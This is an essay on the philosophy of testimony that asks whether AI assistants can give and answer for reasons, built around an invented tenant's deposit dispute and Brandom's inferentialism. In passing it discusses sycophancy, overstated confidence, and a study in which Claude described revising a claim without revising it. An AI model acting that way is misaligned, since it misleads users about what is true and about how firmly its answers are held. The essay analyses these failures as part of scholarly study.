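# Whether AI assistants can be epistemic agents that give reasons, or only authorities for their users

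## Oracles, authorities and partners in reasoning

AI assistants are conversational systems trained to answer questions and help their users. They run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. People now bring them many of the questions they once took to a search engine, a reference book or a well-informed friend. An assistant usually gives a reason with its answer, and more reasons if the user objects. Philosophers disagree about how to understand this. Some hold that nothing can give reasons unless it can also answer for what it claims, and that assistants cannot. Others regard the best AI systems as a kind of authority, whose answers people may accept because of its record. An assistant might also be an instrument that people learn to read, like a thermometer. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and the justification of belief, and it bears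 on what a person should do with an assistant's answer.

In an invented example, a tenant who is moving out asks an assistant whether the landlord may keep the deposit because the carpet is worn. The assistant says no, because ordinary wear is not chargeable. The tenant objects that the lease requires a new carpet. Who is right depends on local law and does not matter here. The questions are how the tenant should take the "no", and what the assistant owes the tenant after the objection, if it can owe anything.

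### Four ways to take the reply

The tenant could treat the reply as an instrument reading, like a thermometer's, and not expect reasons for it. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that an instrument need not be accurate if it is stable. Anyone who knows that a clock always runs ten minutes fast can still use it to tell the time. Iizuka found that ChatGPT could be used as a translator in a similar way. It regularly got certain philosophical terms wrong ("defeat", a technical word in epistemology, could come out as the Japanese for losing a lawsuit), but a user who had learned these errors could correct them. A tenant who had noticed that an assistant tends to apply another country's housing law could also correct for this, and would end up believing something other than what the reply states. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think that all AI output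 is of this kind. They compare it to a parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" at red things. A listener can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, even though the parrot has not described anything.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) takes its definition of an epistemic authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A source is an authority for a given person on a given subject if it is in a substantially better position than the person on that subject, is able and prepared to help them reach the truth about it, and the person rightly believes this of the source. An assistant might therefore be an authority for the tenant but not for a housing lawyer. If the tenant defers to the assistant, its answer is the tenant's reason for believing that the landlord must return the deposit. Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. Preemptionists think an authority's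 verdict should replace the tenant's own reasons, while defenders of the total evidence view think the tenant should weigh the verdict together with those reasons, including the lease. An oracle here means a source whose answers people accept without its having to defend them. An authority need not be an oracle, since a good doctor can usually explain a diagnosis.

The tenant could also ignore where the reply came from and assess the argument itself, since its strength doesn't depend on who gave it. It has a premise about the law, which the tenant can look up, and it rests on an unstated assumption that the state of this carpet counts as ordinary wear, which the tenant can judge by looking at it. The tenant would then also have to work out whether a clause in the lease overrides the general rule. But many people ask an assistant because they cannot settle such questions themselves.

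A partner in reasoning would have to deal with the lease. It might reply that such a clause has no force, ask for the exact wording, or withdraw the "no". People treat one another this way when someone makes an assertion, which means saying that something is so and being answerable for it. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, from whom Sparrow and Flenady borrow their parrot, a speaker who makes a claim commits to defending it and must be entitled to make it. Testimony, in which a speaker tells a hearer that something is so as grounds for believing it, also depends on how people treat one another. In *Group Testimony?*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker builds on Edward Craig's distinction between a mere source of information, such as a clock or a friend's sunburned nose, and a good informant. With a good informant, Craig writes, people treat each other as "subjects with a common purpose,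 rather than as objects". Fricker defends a version of the assurance view, on which telling someone something does more than supply evidence, because it invites the hearer's trust. Trust here goes beyond reliance, which is acting on a source's output or believing it, because someone who trusts can be let down.

The differences are clearest when the answer is wrong. A faulty instrument needs recalibrating, and an authority that makes too many errors loses its standing, but only a partner is accountable for the error.

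### What an assistant is, and how people treat it

Two questions in this debate are easy to confuse. The first is whether the assistant makes claims and holds or gives them up for reasons. The second is what attitude users should take to its replies.

In an example Fricker takes from Annette Baier, Kant's neighbours set their day by his regular habits. If he sleeps in, their morning goes wrong, but he has not let them down, any more than a slow clock would. Fricker then imagines one of them asking him the time. If he reads it off a watch he knows is unreliable and does not warn her, he does let her down. Kant is an epistemic agent in both cases, even though he serves as a timepiece in the first, so using something as an instrument does not show that it is one. Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the user treats the assistant's output. A belief comes "by regarding as a testifier" if the user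 takes the output at face value, and "by regarding as an instrument" if the user treats it as raw material for some other conclusion. This classification applies whatever the assistant is, so a tenant who argues with an assistant as with a friend does not make it answerable by doing so.

Deciding whether an assistant is an epistemic agent does not settle how to use it. A thermometer is not an agent, yet it deserves considerable reliance. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) compares two ways a clinician might use the same general-purpose model. The clinician could consult it alone, or use it inside a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, visually separates them from the model's own synthesis, shows conflicts among sources and requires the clinician to countersign every statement before it enters the record. *Beyond Epistemia* grants that these features do not give the model beliefs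 or purposes, but they still improve the clinician's practice.

The phrase "epistemic agent" is relevant to both questions. In the sense that matters most for the tenant's objection, an epistemic agent forms, defends and revises claims in light of reasons, though accounts differ on what this takes. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set aside the dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and actively shapes what others come to know. That definition is sensible for people concerned about effects on society, but a system could satisfy it without ever answering an objection, so it can't be used to settle whether the assistant is the tenant's partner.

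"Authority" has the same ambiguity. Lange notes that some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate reasons for its judgments, while others require only that it be in a superior, reliable position. He sides with the second group, partly because AI systems so clearly seem to serve as authorities already. A defender of the first view can reply that people may treat something as an authority when it isn't one.

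### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model computes which tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) are likely to come next in a text. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In training, the model predicts the continuations of an enormous body of human writing, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. The parameters come to store a great deal of information about the world. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the example of a model completing "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". In his view, the user has in effect asked which words are likely to follow that phrase in human text.

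A model fresh from this training continues documents and does not reliably hold conversations. Shanahan describes an early remedy, in which the application places a short, hidden sample dialogue with a knowledgeable AI before the user's question, so that a helpful answer becomes the likely continuation. Developers also fine-tune the model on example dialogues, then reward it for replies that score well. The score may come from human raters, from an automatic check where the answer allows one, or from another model that grades the reply against a list of criteria. Shanahan says that a model trained on human ratings produces likely words that raters would also approve of, but raters can approve of inaccurate replies. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its replies less accurate. If the assistant drops its "no" as soon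 as the tenant mentions the lease, the reason may be sycophancy or the strength of the objection.

This later training also shapes what an assistant writes about itself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced assistants' standard denial of consciousness through the stages of training. This wording was almost absent from the large body of text that models first learn from but common in the small set of example dialogues, and training on preferences then suppressed the alternatives. Assistants may learn to write "I am sure about this" in a similar way.

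The conversation serves as the model's working memory. *PatchLens* (2026), a study that teaches non-experts how chatbots work, explains in a quiz answer that the application adds the relevant past text to the input and that the model itself does not change between conversations. So when the tenant objects, the model receives the original question, its own earlier answer and the objection as one text to continue, and it can revise its answer in that text. A good objection from one tenant does not affect the answers the next tenant gets unless developers later train the model on it.

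Many assistants also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. Shanahan describes how the technique began with prompts containing a few worked examples. Models that continued in the same step-by-step style got more problems right, and developers have since trained models to do this unprompted. Whether a trace accurately records how the model reached its answer is an empirical question. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely the stated reasons match the actual process.

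Finally, an assistant may search the web or a document store and place what it finds in the input. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model cannot have beliefs because it cannot check its words against anything outside its text. He allowed that the argument is weaker for a whole system that consults outside sources, although he still thought such systems very unlike people. Assistants now search routinely, so we can no longer conclude much about the product the tenant is using from an argument about the bare model.

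### From a list of sources to one answer

A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of independent web pages. A tenant who types in the deposit question may see a government page, a letting agent's blog, a tenants' charity and a forum thread, and can tell what kind of source each one is. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes generative search as a language model retrieving material from the web and composing a single response. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) compares this to a librarian who summarises the books at the desk and still gives visitors a list of titles, though most feel less inclined to go to the shelves.

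In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that the ranked list left users to compare sources and judge their credibility, while a system that gives a single answer searches, evaluates and combines sources in one step. They conclude that the system now judges the sources instead of the user, and so becomes an oracle.

The evidence on selection supports them. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several systems. Google's ordinary results gave nine or ten links per query. A GPT model with web search cited a median of three sources, and only a quarter of the hundred sites it cited most were shared with Google's ordinary results. Words of doubt, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", were also 40% rarer in the GPT model's replies when it searched than when it answered from its parameters alone, and 60% rarer in Google's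 AI summaries. Huang and colleagues describe the language of confidence as preserved, but they also counted 30% and 50% fewer words of certainty, so the change in tone was less one-sided than their description suggests.

Users have little chance of noticing how an AI assistant selected its sources. Government pages matter for a question about tenancy law, and studies disagree even on whether AI answers favour them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, using searches from March 2025, found that 6% of the links in Google's AI summaries led to US government sites, compared with 2% in ordinary results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that generative search was significantly less likely to draw on governmental and educational institutions.

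It is harder to show that users have stopped judging. In Pew's data from 900 American adults, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. These data are observational, and the two sets of searches differ. A summary appeared for 53% of searches of ten words or more and for 8% of those with one or two words. Around two-thirds of all searches, with or without a summary, also ended without a click on any result, so the typical user was never the careful comparer of sources that Gutoreva and colleagues describe. Still, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of assistants, also found limited use of sources. Rates of hovering over or clicking on references stayed below 25% on every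 system, and satisfaction stayed high even where the references were less accurate.

Giving people a single answer does not necessarily narrow what they read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment in which *The Washington Post* randomly gave some readers an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual search results. Across 37,561 readers, the answers made collective attention more diverse. But all the articles came from the newspaper's own archive, so the readers had no unfamiliar sources to judge.

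*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the opposite shift, in which evaluation passes from the system to the user and becomes easier to skip. The two descriptions are compatible, because the system chooses and weighs the sources, and the user is left to check the result with less information.

A small model of Iizuka's shows how much that checking can help. Let *a* be the probability that the assistant's output is true, and *b* the probability that the user sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. A belief formed this way is true with probability *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If the assistant is right 60% of the time and the user sorts correctly 90% of the time, the result is about 93%. If the user sorts correctly only half the time, it is 60%, the assistant's own rate. We can't assume the higher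 figure, because Iizuka doubts that people's sense for human error carries over to machines, and Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots pose a new difficulty for the strategies people use with familiar sources. Readers can tell whose interests a letting agent's blog serves, and they can often tell how little the author of a forum thread knows. When an assistant draws on either source, the sentence it writes can read just like one based on the statute.

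## What giving and asking for reasons requires

The tenant may not be able to tell whether the assistant based its "no" on a statute or on a letting agent's blog, but can still object to it. How much the assistant's response matters depends on what an epistemic agent is, and there are at least three accounts of that.

### Three accounts of an epistemic agent

On the narrowest account, an epistemic agent governs its own beliefs. Marchal and colleagues take this idea from the philosophers Gunn and Lynch, who define epistemic agency as the ability to change what someone knows or understands in pursuit of a goal. In the narrow sense, the agent questions its own beliefs and ends up with better justified ones. Someone who lies awake wondering whether they were right about the carpet exercises this kind of agency with nobody else present. It is hard to say whether an assistant could, because we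 would first have to show that it has a belief about the deposit.

Gunn and Lynch also recognise a broad sense, in which the agent changes things outside itself, for instance by adding to a shared body of knowledge or altering how people evaluate evidence. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, adopt a functional definition of this kind. They set the narrow question aside because they think the effects of these systems on people and other systems are what matter for ethics and safety. They imagine, for example, a future archivist agent that reorganises stores of knowledge on its own and so changes what people can find. They want such agents to be falsifiable, but they make this a condition for trusting an agent, not part of the definition.

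On the third account, agency is a standing among other people. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that saying someone knows something places them in what he called the space of reasons, where people justify what they say and must be able to do so, rather than describing an inner state. Robert Brandom developed this into a detailed theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his view, being an epistemic agent depends on what others may demand of you, so it is more like being a debtor or a witness than like having good eyesight. The tenant's objection is such a demand, so this account offers the most guidance of the three on what should happen next.

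### Commitment, entitlement and the score

Brandom calls the practice the game of giving and asking for reasons. Its basic move is the assertion, and anyone who makes one takes on a commitment. In an example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), someone who claims that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to France being a sovereign country and to Paris being a city in France. The speaker may not have thought of either. Brandom distinguishes the commitments speakers acknowledge from those that follow from what they have said, and holds speakers to both.

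These consequences go beyond formal logic. Sellars thought "this is an apple, so it is a fruit" was a good inference without a hidden premise about all apples. Brandom calls such steps material inferences. His lecture slides, *Articulating the Structure of Reasons* (2025), describe the content of a sentence as its role as a premise and conclusion in relations of this kind, which is why the theory is called inferentialism. That role depends on what else is taken as given. In Brandom's example, "it's red" supports "it's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry and "it's unripe" if it is a blackberry.

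Entitlement is the right to make a claim. In Millson's account in *Queries and Assertions in Minimally Discursive Practices*, listeners credit a speaker with entitlement unless they have some reason not to. While the entitlement lasts, they may repeat the claim on the speaker's authority. If someone challenges the claim, the speaker has to show entitlement, either by making another claim that supports the first or by deferring to someone else who has made the same claim.

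Two claims are incompatible if a commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "this apple is red" and "this apple is green". People commit themselves to incompatible claims, often without noticing. Once someone points out the clash, they have to withdraw or repair one of the claims. Withdrawing a claim also removes support from anything that rested on it, and the withdrawal binds the speaker from then on.

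Each participant keeps a record of what everyone, including themselves, is committed and entitled to. Brandom calls this record the score. There is no official scorer, and two people's scores for the same speaker can differ because each uses their own beliefs to work out what follows from the speaker's commitments.

### The deposit dispute, move by move

The table below gives the score the tenant would keep for the assistant, assuming an assistant can have one. The last five rows are alternative replies to the objection.

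| Move | The assistant's score | What the assistant owes |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers "no" | Committed to the claim that the landlord may not keep the deposit for the carpet, and so to the claim that a deduction for a new carpet would be improper. Entitled by default | Nothing until someone challenges it |
| It adds that ordinary wear is not chargeable | Also committed to the general rule and, without saying so, to the claim that this carpet shows only ordinary wear | A defence of either claim on request |
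| The tenant objects that the lease requires a new carpet | Entitlement to the "no" is suspended if the clause binds the tenant | A reply |
| Defence: "A clause like that has no force" | Keeps the "no" and takes on a new commitment, that the rule on wear overrides the lease | A reason for the new claim, if the tenant asks |
| Question: "What exactly does the clause say?" | No new claim, and the "no" stays suspended | A reply that makes use of the tenant's answer |
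| Revision: "No, unless the clause is valid where you live" | A conditional claim replaces the "no" | Consistency later on, for instance by not drafting a letter that demands the whole deposit unconditionally |
| Withdrawal: "I was wrong, the landlord can charge you" | Loses the "no" and takes on the opposite claim | A reason for the opposite claim, and a corrected rule |
| Concession without withdrawal: "Yes, the clause binds you, but the answer is still no" | Committed to two claims that the tenant takes to be incompatible, and entitled to neither | A withdrawal of one, or an explanation of how both can be true |

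An assistant that withdraws its answer has to do more than apologize. The old rule and the description of the carpet together still support "no", so the assistant has to say which of them was wrong, or that the rule has an exception for leases like this one. It has also made a new claim, that the landlord can charge, and it may have no better support for this than it had for the "no". An assistant that gives way to please the tenant still has to justify both the withdrawal and the new claim. Experiments are needed to find out how often assistants give way like this.

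Whether the tenant's objection challenges the assistant's "no" depends on what the listener believes. A lease can require a new carpet even if the law forbids the landlord to enforce that clause, so the objection contradicts the "no" only if the listener also assumes that the clause binds the tenant. The tenant probably assumes this. A housing lawyer who knew that such clauses are void would hear only a remark about the lease. To reply well, the assistant has to identify the tenant's unstated assumption and address it, even if the assistant does not share it.

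An assistant could also avoid most of these obligations by saying very little. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes how a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving low probability to both a conclusion and its denial. The paper therefore measures commitment separately from coherence, on the hypothesis that improving one often makes the other worse. The answer "It depends on your lease and on where you live" would be nearly impossible to refute and wouldn't help the tenant much, but it might be all the assistant is entitled to say if it doesn't know which country the tenant lives in. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's terms to describe the opposite fault, asserting something more strongly than its support allows. Readers then use the overstated claim as a premise. A tenant who reads that the landlord has "no right whatsoever" to charge may turn down a reasonable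 settlement.

### Parrots and informants

Brandom uses the example of a parrot that squawks at red things to distinguish a reliable response from a claim. The parrot might be better at spotting red than a person with poor eyesight, but its squawk doesn't commit it to the thing being coloured or rule out the thing being green, and there is no point in asking it for a reason. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, quotes Sellars's version of the point, that words describe objects only because they place those objects "in a space of implications", and are otherwise mere labels.

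Sparrow and Flenady compare AI output to this parrot. But an assistant that writes that something is red will usually also write, if asked, that it is coloured and not green, which the parrot cannot do. The comparison therefore needs a further premise, that writing out the consequences of a sentence is different from being bound by them. A model trained only on text also lacks the parrot's ability to respond to red things, and Brandom's own theory gives perception a role in meaning. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) suggests that a text-only model may fit only a more extreme version of the theory that leaves perception out, while a model that also takes in images could fit Brandom's.

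Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, such as a nose or a clock. He observed that informants can respond to the point of a question as well as to its wording. An assistant seems to do this when it answers a tenant's question with "no, and photograph the carpet before you hand back the keys", so it behaves more like an informant than a mere source.

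Brandom requires more of a speaker than being a helpful informant. On his account, someone who tells you something also gives you the right to repeat it and to refer doubters back to them. Suppose the tenant writes to the landlord that an assistant has confirmed the deposit is due. The landlord can ask the same assistant, but normally in a new conversation, where it has not given that answer and may well give the opposite one. It isn't clear that such a system is a speaker to whom the tenant can refer the landlord.

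### Why asking belongs in the test

The discussion so far has mostly covered the assistant's answers. Millson argues that a practice made up only of assertions could not be a game of giving and asking for reasons, because nobody in it would have to give a reason.

Brandom thinks the simplest way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it. In Millson's example, Jim asserts one thing, Susan asserts something incompatible, and Emma keeps score. Emma credits both of them with entitlement by default. But incompatibility is symmetric, so Jim's claim challenges Susan's as much as hers challenges his. Each suspends the other's entitlement, and a claim without entitlement is no longer a legitimate challenge, so neither of them is obliged to justify anything. Millson calls this a justificatory stalemate. The rules permit Susan to break it by volunteering a reason, but Millson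 argues that they must oblige someone to give one.

A defender of Brandom might say that when two speakers' claims clash, both are obliged to give reasons. Millson expects any such repair to be ad hoc, with some justification, since on Brandom's account only a legitimate challenge creates that obligation. But Millson's argument is about the minimum a group of speakers would need to have a language, and people who use assistants can already ask questions. The argument matters for assistants because a test of only how they answer leaves out asking for reasons, which is half of the practice.

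Millson's remedy is to ask "How do you know that?" The question contradicts nothing, so it doesn't put the asker's own entitlement at risk. It is addressed to a particular person, who must then justify the claim or reject the demand. Even silence counts as one or the other. If the answer is good, the asker gains the right to make the claim too. The question can be improper, and the person asked may challenge it.

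An assistant that asks "Which country are you in?" is filling a gap in its information. If it asks "What makes you think the clause is binding?", it is treating the tenant as having made a claim and asking for the grounds. To ask for reasons at the right moment, the assistant would need to notice that the tenant's objection depends on the clause being binding and that the tenant hasn't supported this. It would then have to take the answer into account. If the tenant replies that the landlord said so, the assistant has to judge whether the landlord's word is enough to entitle the tenant to the claim. If the tenant quotes the statute, the assistant may have to give up the "no". It should also be able to justify the question if the tenant asks why it matters.

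Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, includes a similar condition in the definition of speaking. A speaker must care how others assess what they say and take part in assessing what others say. An assistant that only defends itself or gives way would fail the second part of this condition, even if all its answers were right.

### Right moves and standing

People who apply Brandom's test to language models often reach opposite conclusions because they interpret the test differently. On one reading, an assistant passes if it makes the right moves, such as drawing the consequences of what it has written, supporting it when challenged and withdrawing it when it has to. The other reading requires normative standing, meaning that the claims are the assistant's own and others can hold it to them.

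Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the capacity to follow norms and adjust to them through learned patterns, from norm-responsibility, the capacity to recognise oneself as bound by them. In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and explains that they meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town, which Leighton counts as real participation in a linguistic practice. But if the user corrects a factual error and then starts a new conversation, the model may repeat the error, which Leighton takes as a sign that it never took on a commitment to avoid it. Leighton concludes that models are norm-sensitive participants with no norm-responsibility.

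In Brandom's theory, commitments exist because people treat one another as having them. This makes it harder to deny that assistants have standing, since tenants treat assistants as committed to their answers. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) replies that taking part requires both sides to assess each other, whereas a model's output can prompt its reader to keep score although the model keeps none. Brandom also distinguishes being treated as committed from being committed, so the tenants could be mistaken about the assistant.

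Someone who favours the first reading can reply that assistants do keep score, as far as their observable behaviour shows. An assistant might point out that the tenant's draft letter contradicts what the tenant said earlier about the lease, and it is hard to see how a human scorekeeper would act differently. Those who insist on standing will say that the assistant has only produced the sentence a scorekeeper would produce. More transcripts of the same kind won't settle this disagreement, so defenders of the second reading need to explain what would.

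According to Leighton, a norm-responsible system would identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as binding, and reconcile it with what it says in other conversations. Merely retrieving old replies from memory would not be enough. Leighton is not entirely consistent about whether such a system could be built. Leighton argues that better training will not close the gap between a tool and an agent, because the difference is conceptual. But Leighton also limits the paper's claims to current systems and says they lack an architecture for keeping commitments, which sounds like something engineers could try to build.

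### Inferentialism in favour of language models

Marchettoni (2025) argues that any AI system that can play Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons has a place in the space of reasons, however complex its neural network is.

Arai and Tsugawa's argument is mainly about meaning. Programmers wrote rules of formal logic into older AI programs, whereas a language model learns inferences such as "this is an apple, so it is a fruit" from how people use the words. They think this resembles Sellars's material inference. They also think Brandom's theory suits language models because it explains meaning without first requiring a mind with intentions, so one can apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions.

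They then try to account for correctness, which a theory of this sort needs if it is to distinguish what speakers ought to say from what they happen to say. They find it in training on human ratings. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score, by minimising the average of

−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the reply the rater preferred, *y*₂ the other reply, *r* the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. Arai and Tsugawa regard a bad rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, a way of treating a performance as wrong.

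The formula also shows the weakness of the proposal. It includes which reply the rater preferred but not why, so marking down a false claim has the same effect as marking down an unwelcome truth. Brandom objects to theories that cannot distinguish what people do from what is correct, and a record of preferences seems to have the same problem. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a practice can look different from inside and outside, so that participants follow norms where an observer sees only dispositions. That may be true of the raters, who can argue about whether a reply deserved its mark, but it is less clear that the model has an inside view of the practice.

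Arai and Tsugawa don't try to show that models use concepts as rational agents do, and they say it is unclear whether models internally distinguish assertions from other speech acts. Even if they are right about meaning, the assistant's "no" could mean what it ordinarily means without the assistant being answerable for it.

### Inferentialism against them

Muhammad (2026) applied Brandom's test to one exchange in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to answer in 150 to 200 words whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The reply recommended regulation over a ban. Muhammad read it as a set of commitments: adults should be free to choose their relationships, AI companions give real comfort, they also carry risks such as dependency, and a ban would therefore be disproportionate.

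Muhammad then tested these commitments with two more prompts. One asked Claude to reconsider its position in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion because society regulates social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely users, the appeal to free choice no longer supports Claude's conclusion as well as it did, and Claude never revised that appeal. The other prompt stipulated that long-term studies show AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude recognised that this conflicted with its claim about comfort and wrote that a ban "becomes more defensible". But because Claude kept treating the evidence as hypothetical and never said that its earlier claim was false, Muhammad concludes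 that it described a revision without making one.

This is weak evidence for a general verdict, and parts of Claude's conduct are easy to defend. A careful person has no duty to accept a claim backed only by unnamed "studies", and "if that is so, I would have to reconsider" is a reasonable answer. Muhammad replies that this caution lets Claude describe what would defeat its claim without ever accepting the evidence that defeats it. The comparison of companions with dating apps is easier to criticize, because Claude offered it as a reason but didn't explain why the two cases were alike.

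Muhammad also considers the objection that many people would do no better. Muhammad replies that human lapses happen within a practice where people can be held to what they said, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers, and quotes Brandom's remark that no pattern of moves by a single individual would be enough. But if that is right, the experiment could not have come out in Claude's favour, because it tests whether Claude makes the right moves, while Muhammad's reply depends on Claude's standing in the practice. Even if Claude had written "my earlier claim was false" and dropped everything that depended on it, this would only have been another pattern of moves.

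The 2026 article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* relies on standing from the start. According to Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, the article grants that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and take claims back when prompted. But it denies that they follow inferential norms, because they learn only which words tend to occur together. When a child misuses a word, other people treat the use as wrong and expect the child to answer for it, while training only adjusts a model until its output fits a pattern. The article therefore calls the output a simulation of assertion. It also rejects the suggestion that models, like small children, are at an early stage of learning to assert, because it holds that models respond to a different kind of norm. Sambrotta agrees and proposes the term "degenerate speech acts" for utterances that have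 the form of an assertion but no one to take on the commitment.

The appeal to statistics is the weaker part of this argument. In the 2023 paper, Sambrotta drew on Wittgenstein to argue that following a rule does not depend on what goes on inside the speaker. We don't look into a pupil's head to find out whether they can continue a series of numbers. If that holds for people, it should hold for models too, and the fact that a model works by predicting words cannot show that it follows no rules. The critics' case then has to rest on the social question of whether anyone can treat the model's answers as right or wrong in a way that binds it.

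Sambrotta (2023) and Arai and Tsugawa agree that giving and asking for reasons requires something like sanctions, but they disagree about whether models receive any. Arai and Tsugawa think a low rating is enough to count as a sanction. Sambrotta thinks sanctions have to affect the speaker as praise or blame does, and doubts that they can affect a machine that way. The tenant's case somewhat supports this doubt. A rater's low rating may make the next version of the model less likely to tell other tenants "no", but it does not make the assistant retract what it told this tenant.

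## Whether an assistant can answer for what it says

A tenant who gets a wrong answer from a housing adviser can complain, and the adviser then has to explain, apologise or put things right. If the answer came from an AI assistant, it is less clear where to complain. Sparrow and Flenady see no point in complaining to the assistant. They think it never told the tenant anything, because making a claim requires being responsible for it.

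### The testimony gap

Their argument extends an older debate about harm. When a self-driving car kills someone, it can be unfair to blame any person, because nobody could predict or control what the car did, and it seems senseless to blame the car. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if there is such a gap for actions, there is also a "testimony gap" for claims:

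1. Asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines do not assert anything.
4. Words that nobody asserts give no reason for belief unless a person vouches for them.
5. So an assistant's answer can justify a belief only where a person takes responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady take the link between assertion and action from Brandom. In his example, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to do, and so can't really mean them. They make a similar point about ChatGPT, which can write that red things are coloured but cannot stop when a light turns red. This contrast has become less convincing. Driverless cars, which their own introduction mentions, do stop at red lights, and assistants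 now carry out tasks with software tools. An assistant that warns a user about a malicious file and then refuses to open it has acted on its own warning. The argument therefore depends mostly on responsibility.

In Brandom's theory, being responsible for a claim means having a duty to give reasons for it when asked. The responsibility that machines supposedly cannot have is moral, and involves guilt and punishment. Sparrow and Flenady connect the two by pointing out that people feel shame when they miss an obvious detail, that others stop consulting them, and that professions punish serious errors. This shows that a careless claim can be a moral failing, but not that only a full moral agent can make a claim. A nine-year-old who says the shop is shut makes a claim and can give a reason for it ("I tried the door"), although few people would call a nine-year-old a full moral agent. If an assistant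 could be answerable in that limited way, it might assert things without being morally responsible for anything.

Most philosophers who write about AI ethics agree that machines cannot be moral agents. Sparrow and Flenady explain this by arguing that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse and deserving punishment, and of ourselves feeling remorse after blaming it unjustly. People tell remorse from irritation at the consequences by a person's face and voice. If something looks like a filing cabinet, nothing could show that it felt remorse, and Sparrow and Flenady think that no amount of further behaviour would establish that a machine was not just pretending to have feelings.

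People hold companies responsible for what they publish, and a company has no face, although its directors do. Someone we know only from letters is a better counterexample, because we judge whether such a person is sorry from what they write and what they do next. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a letter-writer still has a body, but a body we never see doesn't help us tell remorse from irritation, which was the reason for requiring one. They admit that their explanation is controversial and invite readers to substitute any other reason for thinking that machines cannot be moral agents. This protects the argument, but the conclusion then holds only while the substitute reason remains true. If the reason is that today's systems have no interests, a later system that had some might be able to make assertions.

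The fourth step is the least secure. Sparrow and Flenady write that an AI system's outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for them, yet they also accept that a reliable parrot's squawk is evidence of something red. They reply that someone who has watched a machine over time may form beliefs from its output, but is then responsible for doing so. By that standard, a tenant who has checked an assistant's past answers can vouch for the next one without anyone else's help. But the tenant still lacks another person's word, and so has no one else to hold responsible if the answer is wrong.

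### Vouching for answers nobody has checked

Sparrow and Flenady expect a person who vouches for a machine to be suitably qualified and usually to have some way of telling whether it works. That person need not be able to explain how the machine works inside, and it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has found it reliable over time. But if someone disputes an output, "the machine said so" only excuses the person who vouched for the machine and does not justify the claim.

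The idea that vouching turns an output into a claim someone must defend is easier to apply to a thermometer than to an assistant that answers questions about almost anything. Nobody at the company has checked the answer about this carpet and this lease, and probably nobody there knows that the tenant received it. At most, someone could vouch that the assistant gets, say, nine in ten questions about local tenancy law right. The tenant could reasonably rely on that, but the person who vouched for the rate has not committed to this particular "no" and has not broken their word if it is wrong. Vouching for the system as a whole therefore does not oblige anyone to defend each of its answers.

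An institution could instead make a named person answer for every output. Sparrow and Flenady consider this unjust if the person had no way to check the outputs, because that person would be responsible for claims they never made and perhaps could not have made.

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that, when the stakes are high, an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate of entitlement, which an auditor can verify and the public can contest. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". For the tenant, a certificate might cite the statute and show how it applies to worn carpets. This would make vouching for a claim less risky, though the assistant might return "Undetermined" to many questions people ask. A certificate shows the grounds for a claim, but it does not make the system answerable, so people still have to take responsibility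 for the claim.

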